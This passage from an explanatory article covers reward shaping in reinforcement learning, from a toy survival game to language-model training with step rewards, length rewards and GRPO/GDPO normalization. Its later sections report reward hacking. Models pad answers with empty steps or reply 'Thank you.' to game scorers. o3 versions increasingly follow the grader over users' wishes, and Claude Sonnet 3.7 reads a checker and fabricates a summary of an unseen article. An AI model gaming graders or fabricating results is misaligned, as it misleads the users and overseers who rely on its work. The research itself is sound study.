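| Does both once, discounted | 0.1 | 0.099 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0 |
| Repeats the loop forever | 5.0 | 0 |

With the flat reward, the loop still earns more than the 4.5 from eating, even though it takes two steps. Using the potential instead reduces the loop's earnings to zero.

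In the original game, the agent picks up a stone and throws it away in a single step, so its pack is clear before and after. The extra reward for that step is 0.099 − 0.1 = −0.001, the same as for standing still with a clear pack. An agent that repeats this step forever has a return of −0.1. An agent that keeps its pack clear and only eats also loses 0.1, so its return is about 4.4.

The agent still gets an immediate reward for clearing a cluttered pack. Unlike a one-time reward, it can be earned again if the pack refills, because the agent lost the same potential when the pack filled. The designer also doesn't need to know how far away the food is. With a potential of 5 instead of 0.1, clearing the pack would earn 4.95, cluttering it would lose 5, and eating would still be optimal. But a potential that large could discourage an inexperienced agent from picking up anything, including food.

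### What happens when the game ends

The potential added on one step cancels only when the next step subtracts it. If the game ends first, the agent keeps the potential of its last state, which can change the optimal policy.

Suppose the designer gives a potential of 2 to holding food, and the game lasts exactly twenty steps without discounting. The agent reaches the food on step 19 and earns 2 points for picking it up. If it eats on step 20, it earns 1 point for the meal but loses the 2 points for holding food, so it finishes with 1 point. If it holds the food until the game ends, it finishes with 2 points, so the best policy is not to eat.

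The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every game. An agent still holding food then loses its 2 points on the last step and finishes with nothing, while the agent that ate keeps its 1 point. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this rule also applies when a time limit ends the game. That is correct if the learner counts all reward after the limit as zero. If the learner instead adds an estimate of what it could have earned later, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for artificial cut-offs, the last state should keep its normal potential. That estimate already has the potential subtracted, so setting the potential to zero would subtract it twice.

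Metoyer's reward for reducing needs was close to potential-based, but the agents kept the benefit of low needs when the game ended, so they could gain from the reward without reaching the goal.

### A wrong base reward stays wrong

Shaping with a potential doesn't change which behaviour is best under the base reward. Suppose the designer keeps the flat 0.1 for discarding in place and adds a potential that rises as the agent approaches the food. The returns in the camp become 10 − Φ for discarding forever and 4.5 − Φ for eating, where Φ is the potential of the camp. Discarding still returns 5.5 more than eating, whatever the potential. The designer has to remove the reward for discarding from the base reward before shaping can help.

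For the same reason, Müller and Kudenko point out that shaping cannot create an incentive to finish at the goal. If every ending of a game earns the same base reward, an agent has no lasting reason to prefer one ending to another of the same length.

The potential also adds no lasting reward for a clear pack. An optimal agent will clear its pack only if that helps it eat. A designer who cares about tidiness for its own sake still needs to give it a small weight in the base reward or set a limit on clutter.

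### Choosing a potential that speeds up learning

The guarantee covers the optimal policy but not how long the agent takes to find it. The most informative potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy, or the return the agent can expect from there. In the camp this is about 4.54. One step closer to the food it is about 4.58, and the extra reward for taking that step is 0.99 × 4.58 − 4.54, or zero. Throwing a stone instead leaves the agent in the camp and gives it 0.99 × 4.54 − 4.54, or about −0.045. This is the negative of the break-even reward, because it is what the agent loses by setting out one step later. With this potential, the agent can recognize a wasted step immediately, without first completing the trip.

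A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes two estimates that Ng and colleagues used on grids where the agent loses 1 point per move. Moves went in the intended direction about 80 percent of the time, so the researchers divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the steps remaining, and used the negative of that number as the potential. In a second grid, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. If the whole course takes about t steps, the potential after n flags is −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, so each flag raises it by t/5, or 10 points on a 50-step course.

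*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that a Q-learning agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose table starts with the potentials as its entries. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, while a bad one gives it false estimates to unlearn.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the Q-table starts with the wrong values. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential. When the entries started at zero, the agents learned quickly, though their performance took longer to settle. When the entries started at 1 or −1, the agents had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. With this potential, the agent earns zero for the best action and less for any other. If the entries start at 1, every action looks worse once the agent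 has tried it, so it keeps switching to untried ones. If they start at −1, even a poor action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent repeats it.

Discounting causes a related problem, because it can make the extra reward negative even for a step towards the goal. When the potential is positive, it has to rise by more than about 1 percent in a step for the extra reward to be positive at a discount factor of 0.99, and by more than about 11 percent at 0.9. Suppose the potential is zero in the camp and rises by 0.05 with each step towards the food. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent at a potential of 0.5 earns 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005 for its next step forward. Standing still earns −0.05, so stepping forward is still the better choice. But if the agent's table of value estimates starts at zero, its estimate for stepping forward drops below its estimates for actions it hasn't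 tried.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential of every state except the end states by the same constant. If a neural network's untrained estimates are all about 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the designer subtracts 0.5 from each potential. This adds 0.005 to every ordinary step, just enough to stop the estimates from falling when nothing has happened. But entering any end state now earns an extra 0.5. If starvation ends the game, an inexperienced agent may favor starving, although the optimal policy is unchanged. Müller and Kudenko tested the shift on grids and on two standard control tasks with neural networks.

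A potential can also reward moves in the wrong direction. Suppose a river separates the camp from the food, and the only bridge is in the opposite direction. If the potential depends on the straight-line distance to the food, the agent is rewarded for walking to the river bank and penalized for walking toward the bridge. The rewards add up to the correct total over the whole trip, but an agent that explores little may never complete it. Parr notes that a terrible potential can waste exploration but that the damage is limited, because the optimal policy remains the same. That helps an agent stuck on the river bank only if training continues long enough for it to find the bridge.

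### Shaping with neural networks

The benefit also depends on the learning method. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping doesn't change the average update of a basic policy-gradient method, and can make individual updates noisier. Such a method judges an action by the whole return that follows it. The extra rewards in that return add up to −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in the state. The potential therefore acts only as a baseline and doesn't help the agent find food. Methods that estimate values as they go can still benefit, because they learn from each extra reward before later ones cancel it.

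Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. It hardly sped up learning, but agents trained with it were much less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards than agents trained with ordinary bonuses. That may matter more than speed to a designer who is unsure how large to make a small reward.

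Recent methods take the potential from the learner. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), the potential is the agent's current estimate of each state's value, which changes throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this approach sped up training across a set of Atari games. A designer can also solve a simplified version of the task and use its values as the potential. If the designer has already solved a small survival game to check the reward, they could reuse the values from that solution.

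*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds the potential with models that process images and text, and keeps improving it during training. The guarantee survives these changes if the agent gains the same potential on entering a state as it loses on leaving it. However, many neural-network learners store old experience and train on it repeatedly. If the stored rewards come from an outdated potential, the gains and losses may no longer match. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that proofs for table-based learners do not establish how these methods behave with neural networks and replayed experience.

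### Learning how far to trust a bonus

Gupta and colleagues propose learning how much weight to give a designer's bonus. One of their tests is a grid where the agent earns 100 points at the goal and 50 whenever it enters the centre square. The designer means the 50 points to mark progress, but an agent can collect them repeatedly by stepping out of the centre and back in. At a discount factor of 0.99, an extra two-step loop lowers the discounted value of the goal reward by about 2 points and adds roughly 50. Agents that learned from the plain sum of the two rewards were liable to cycle around the centre.

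The method, called BARFI, trains an agent on a blend of the base reward, the bonus and a learned correction. It then scores the resulting policy on the base reward alone, adjusts the blend to raise that score, and repeats the process as the agent trains further. BARFI also adjusts the discount factor used in training, and favours blends that work when this factor is small, since those give the agent earlier feedback on whether an action was good. In the grid, BARFI learned to penalize entering the centre square.

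Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with two simpler methods on two tasks, balancing a pole (CartPole) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). Higher scores are better.

| Task and bonus | BARFI | Plain sum | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, bonus for good actions | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| CartPole, bonus for bad actions | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, bonus for good actions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
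| MountainCar, bonus for speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Simply adding a good bonus worked at least as well as BARFI. BARFI's advantage was that a bad bonus did it little harm.

Three of the four potential-based results come from misapplying the method, which requires a potential that scores states, to bonuses that scored actions. Gupta and colleagues put the action bonus into the formula, adding the discounted bonus for the next action and subtracting the bonus for the current one. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the subtracted bonus for the current action, so a bonus for good actions becomes a penalty. That would explain why the agent failed with good advice and succeeded with bad advice. It doesn't explain the failure with the speed bonus, since a car's speed is part of its state, but that failure is consistent with the proof that potential-based shaping leaves the average policy-gradient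 update unchanged.

Another experiment tested misweighted rewards. A simulated running robot received a reward for moving forward and a small penalty for the force in its joints. With the original penalty, the robot learned to run under every method. When the researchers made the penalty four times as large, only BARFI and a slower variant of it made progress.

In the survival game, BARFI could learn to ignore a bonus for discarding if the base reward covered only meals. If the base reward also covered discarding, BARFI would not help, because its outer level would favour throwing stones too. The agent must also eat sometimes, or the outer level has no meals to learn from.

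### Adding the shaping later in training

A designer can also delay the shaping. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, trained agents first with a reward only for reaching a goal, then added a potential that rises as the agent gets closer. Their potential is the greatest possible distance minus the actual distance, so it is highest at the goal, and a program that ends the game there has to reset it to zero for the guarantee to hold. The researchers switched rewards after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training:

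| Task | Goal reward only | Shaping throughout | Switch at 1/12 | Switch at 1/6 | Switch at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0 | 64 | 66 | 66 | 94 |
| Lunar Lander | 143 | 140 | 139 | 63 | 169 |
| CartPole with moving goals | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 25.8 |

In every task, agents that started without shaping and switched to it at the best time outperformed agents that had shaping throughout. Park and colleagues suggest that the early phase without shaping lets agents explore freely. They compare this to an experiment by the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats that had first wandered a maze without food outperformed the others once food appeared. Robot-arm agents trained in the reverse order, with shaping first and then without it, scored zero at all three switching times.

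The best time to switch is less certain than the top scores suggest. On the robot arm, two of the three switch times did hardly better than shaping throughout training, and in Lunar Lander one did far worse on average, with huge variation between runs. All three clearly helped only in the playroom maze. Park and colleagues conclude that the best time to switch is within the first third of training, but they compared only switches made in that period, so a later one could still be better.

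## The same imbalance in training language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first train it to predict existing text, and many then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks whose answers a program can check. *HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one 1 point if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens in answers that score above average more likely and the tokens in answers that score below average less likely. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each new token is an action.

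A model that rarely finds the correct answer learns little from this reward, and the reward does nothing to keep answers short or tidy. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards, each with its own cheap action:

| Small reward for | Cheap action | Repeatable within one answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Using the required format | Putting any answer at all in the right layout | No |
| Keeping the answer short | Guessing without working the problem out | No |
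| Calling a tool, such as a web search | Making calls the answer doesn't need | Yes |
| Each reasoning step that looks correct | Writing easy steps that lead nowhere | Yes |

Rewards for steps and tool calls add up within an answer, just as rewards for discards add up in the survival game. A model can collect a format or length reward only once per answer, so these rewards can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer through repetition. They can still do harm because they are much easier to earn.

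### Adding up the scores of single steps

A process reward model is a second neural network that scores each step of a solution for correctness. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added these scores to the reward for a correct answer when training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its score of at most 1.

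The model learned to write more and more steps. When it was asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole answer earned 146 points.

The step scores are added without discounting, so the break-even point is easy to find. Six steps that score 0.93 each add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. If each step scores 0.12, it takes 42 steps.

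The way the scorer's training data was labelled may explain why empty steps scored so well. Gao and colleagues had another model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. An empty step rarely prevents all eight from doing so, which makes it easy for that step to be labelled correct.

Unlike the stone-thrower, who has to give up discards to fetch a meal, a language model can solve the problem, pad its answer afterwards and collect both rewards, as long as it stays within the length limit. The reward as written therefore favoured a correct answer followed by a lot of padding. The trained model's accuracy fell anyway, which looks at least partly like a failure of learning. When the step scores add up to more than a hundred points, the 5 points for being correct make little difference to the total.

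Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 gets -0.78, so extra steps can never increase the total.

The other repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the terms in between cancel, as in potential-based shaping. This total depends on the first step the model writes, so Delta can still change the ranking of answers. But it adds at most 1 point, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

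| Reward | Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer plus both | 31.4% |

The 11.2 percent comes from the first of five rounds of training, because accuracy fell further after that. Clip and Delta prevented this damage, but even together they beat the plain reward for correct answers by less than one point.

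Gao and colleagues also found that a fixed penalty for each step could still favour padded answers over correct ones. For example, a penalty of 0.5 leaves a net reward of 0.43 for a step that scores 0.93.

### Scoring an answer by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding the step scores is the mistake. They instead score an answer by its worst step, since one wrong step can ruin a solution.

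One of their examples is a nine-step answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The steps scored 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The first three explain the approach, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The table compares this answer with two variations:

| Answer | Sum of scores | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| All nine steps | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| All nine steps, plus ten easy steps that score 0.9 each | 11.54 | −0.70 |
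| Only the first three steps | 2.71 | 0.75 |

Padding more than quadruples the sum but leaves the minimum unchanged.

The two rules also assign credit differently. With the sum, each step's credit is its own score plus all the scores after it. The credit is 2.54 for the first step and 0.82 for the third, but negative from the fourth step on, so the model becomes more likely to explain an approach and less likely to carry it out. Cheng and colleagues use a weighted sum that approximates the minimum by giving the worst steps the most weight. In their illustration, this makes all nine steps less likely and reduces the probability of the first wrong step the most.

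They tested both rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for correct answers did not prevent this. The minimum worked far better:

| Reward | Average on five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 39.5 | 37.5 |
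| Correct answer only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Minimum step score, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The combined reward's lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where the model trained with it scored 82.5 and the models trained with the other two rewards scored 60. On the two other models in the study, it also beat the next-best reward by two to three points. Step scores more clearly sped up training, since models that received them reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent of the training steps.

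The last row of the worked example shows a weakness of the minimum. An answer that stops after three good steps scores 0.75, so the model can do well by stopping before it makes a mistake. When Cheng and colleagues trained on the minimum alone, this became extreme, and from about step 270 the model replied with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer reads an answer from beginning to end and can't detect that no solution will follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

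That protection depended on the size of the step rewards. When the researchers doubled them for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Just before the collapse, the model began writing long, repetitive answers that the checking program accepted as correct.

A correction for length can also go too far. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score from every step. This penalized answers with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both meaningless repetition and too few steps among the common exploits, so a designer who caps rewards for extra steps should also check what the shortest possible answer earns.

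### An easy reward next to a hard one

Format and length rewards don't accumulate, but a model can learn to collect them even when that means giving fewer correct answers. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, was earning the length reward almost every time. Its accuracy fell over the same period and recovered only later.

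Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way a popular training method, GRPO, combines rewards. GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer and compares the total with those of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes two answers, A and B. Answer A is wrong and too long, so it earns nothing. The table shows the advantage of answer B in two cases:

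| Answer B | Total reward | Advantage with joint normalization | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short but wrong | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Short and correct | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

GRPO normalizes the rewards jointly, after adding them, so it reinforces a short wrong answer as strongly as a short correct one. GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so it reinforces the correct answer twice as strongly as the wrong one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that joint normalization gives the same update for any two mixes of rewards with the same weighted total.

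Separate normalization doesn't always distinguish such mixes either. Suppose two of three answers are correct but too long, and the other is short but wrong. Each total is 1, so joint normalization gives every answer an advantage of zero. If the two rewards have equal weights, separate normalization also gives zero, because the normalized values cancel. Liu and colleagues nevertheless use a case like this to argue for their method.

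In their experiments, separate normalization still did better on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest:

| Model | AIME accuracy before training | Joint normalization | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

However, both methods left all three models less accurate on AIME than before training, though their answers became much shorter. The share of the smallest model's AIME answers that exceeded the length limit fell from 91.5 percent to 10.8 percent with joint normalization and 6.5 percent with separate normalization. Accuracy often improved on easier benchmarks.

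Lowering the weight of the length reward doesn't always correct the imbalance. At a weight of 1, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one, and at 0.5 it earns half as much. But when Liu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.75 and then to 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1-7B, the share of answers over the limit barely changed. It clearly rose on AIME only at 0.25. They conclude that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, changing the weights doesn't reliably change which one the model optimizes.

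Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. A short wrong answer then earns nothing, a long correct one earns 1 point and a short correct one earns 2. The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME were:

| Length reward | Normalization | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | Joint | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
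| Only if the answer is correct | Joint | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if the answer is correct | Separate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last of these combinations raised accuracy above the model's 55.4 percent before training. The condition improved accuracy about as much as the change in normalization did.

A designer can apply the same fix to the survival game by rewarding the agent for discarding stones only if it has eaten within the last fifty steps. An agent that never ate and discarded stones until it starved would then earn nothing for them. But it could still eat once and discard stones for most of the next fifty steps, so this reward would still need a cap.

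### Objections to normalizing each reward separately

When rewards are summed, the one with the widest range can dominate the others. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to use GDPO, which puts every reward on the same scale. But a designer may have chosen different scales on purpose. If a correct answer earns 10 points and a correct format earns 1, normalizing each reward separately removes that difference. The designer then has to restore the priorities with weights applied after normalization, which GDPO allows.

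Separate normalization can also magnify a small reward that nearly every answer already earns. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, eight of them correct. All are in the right format except one of the correct ones. With 1 point for each property and equal weights, the advantages before GDPO's final rescaling are:

| Answer | From correctness | From format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.22 |
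| Wrong, right format | −0.97 | 0.25 | −0.72 |
| Correct, wrong format | 0.97 | −3.75 | −2.78 |

The correct answer with a formatting mistake ends up far below the wrong answers. With joint normalization, it would have tied with them. The format reward causes this gap because it hardly varies within the group, and dividing by its small standard deviation greatly magnifies the one exception.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, reports a similar experience. Its team tried four variants of GDPO, and none beat their existing method, which counted the smaller rewards only if the answer was correct. They say that normalizing each reward separately diluted the signal from correct answers. The evidence is weak, because one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory after about 213 steps. But their advice to make small rewards conditional on correctness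 agrees with Liu and colleagues' measurements.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training models to act as caregivers in conversations, raises two other objections to GDPO. The method merges the rewards for separate turns of a conversation into one number before normalizing them, so it can't show which turn was good. It also treats safety as one of five rewards, so a model might make up for an unsafe reply by doing well on the other four. A designer can rule this out by setting a limit for safety instead of a weight.

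### Short guesses without a reward for being short

A model can learn to give short answers even if the designer rewards only correctness. Sana and colleagues point out that GRPO averages its updates over the length of each answer, so each token in a short correct answer gets a larger push than one in a long correct answer. Each token in a long wrong answer also gets only a weak correction.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find faults in mobile networks from measurements, and removed this effect by dividing every update by the average length instead. They also varied how much the model learned from below-average answers. When it ignored them, its answers shrank to 16 tokens on average and its final reward was 0.71. When it gave them 60 percent of their normal weight, its answers averaged 653 tokens and the reward rose to 0.83.

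Both cases used the same reward, and longer answers earned more of it. The short guesses were therefore a failure of learning, similar to the lock-in that can happen when an agent keeps reinforcing what it already does.

### Paying for tool calls and for code that runs

Suppose a designer gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each web search, to encourage it to look things up. Eleven pointless searches earn more than a correct answer. If the model is allowed up to thirty searches, the highest-scoring policy is to make all thirty and then answer correctly, for 4 points. The user gets a correct answer, but only after many unnecessary searches.

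Making the search reward conditional on a correct answer doesn't solve this, because a model that can answer correctly without searching still gets more reward by searching thirty times. The designer also has to limit the number of rewarded searches or reward only the useful ones.

Liu and colleagues did the latter when they trained models to use tools. For each question, the model earned between −3 and 3 points according to how well its tool calls matched a reference set, and another point for the right format. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a tool-use benchmark rose from 17.9 percent to 30.2 percent with joint normalization and 32.8 percent with separate normalization. The share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 4.7 percent to 76.3 and 80.7 percent, respectively.

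In this experiment, the small reward could also be crowded out. When the researchers subtracted the group average but did not divide by the standard deviation, accuracy still reached 29.3 percent, but none of the outputs had the right format.

They also tested a small reward for working code. DeepSeek-R1-7B first trained on programming problems with a reward for the share of tests its program passed, plus a length reward conditional on passing them all. In another run, it also earned 1 point if the program ran without an error. The cheap action here is to write a program that runs but does the wrong thing. With separate normalization, the results without and with the added reward were:

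| Benchmark | Tests passed, without → with | Programs with errors, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% → 67.8% | 23.5% → 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% → 65.6% | 13.2% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% → 69.4% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% → 45.1% | 36.2% → 28.0% |

Errors fell sharply, but the share of tests passed also fell slightly on every benchmark, which is consistent with the model sometimes producing programs that ran but were incorrect. With joint normalization, however, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four benchmarks, so the added reward did not consistently make programs less correct. A program can earn the reward only once, which limits the harm.

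### Small rewards spread over many tasks

Rewards can also add up across tasks. Developers train a language model on many kinds of problems at once, and a habit that earns slightly more on all of them may spread faster than one that earns much more on a single kind.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours traits that work across many environments. One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that.

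The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how inherited traits spread, shows how this could happen:

change in p = η × p × (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of answers that have the trait, d is how much more reward those answers earn on average than the others, and η sets the speed of learning. A trait spreads if d is positive, but slowly at first if it is rare.

Suppose a model divides its training equally among a number of tasks. A special trick earns 1 extra point in one task and nothing elsewhere. A general habit earns only 0.02 extra points, but in every task. Averaged over all the training, the advantages are:

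| Number of tasks | Special trick | General habit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the trick and the habit start out in the same share of answers, the habit spreads faster only when there are more than 50 tasks. This assumes that practising the habit in one task makes it more common in the others. The calculation resembles the one for discards and meals, except that the small reward is available in more tasks instead of at more moments.

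In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* finds that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each pattern of reasoning, while each pattern's success rate stays fairly stable. This supports the view that training selects among existing habits.

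There is also evidence that reward-seeking grows during training in real models. In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured a related behavior, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In one of its eight tests, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only loosely that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

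The researchers compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited such flaws more often, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on the coding tests and 43 percent on the others. The increase may have been larger on coding tests because much of the training involved coding problems, but the behaviour also appeared in unfamiliar tasks. Some of the increase may come from greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes didn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

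The reward for such a habit comes from small flaws that many tasks share, so unlike the discard reward, it doesn't appear in any table the designer wrote. An advantage of 0.02 points would also look harmless in a check of any single task. To detect it, the designer has to compare the average reward of answers with and without the habit over the whole mix of tasks.
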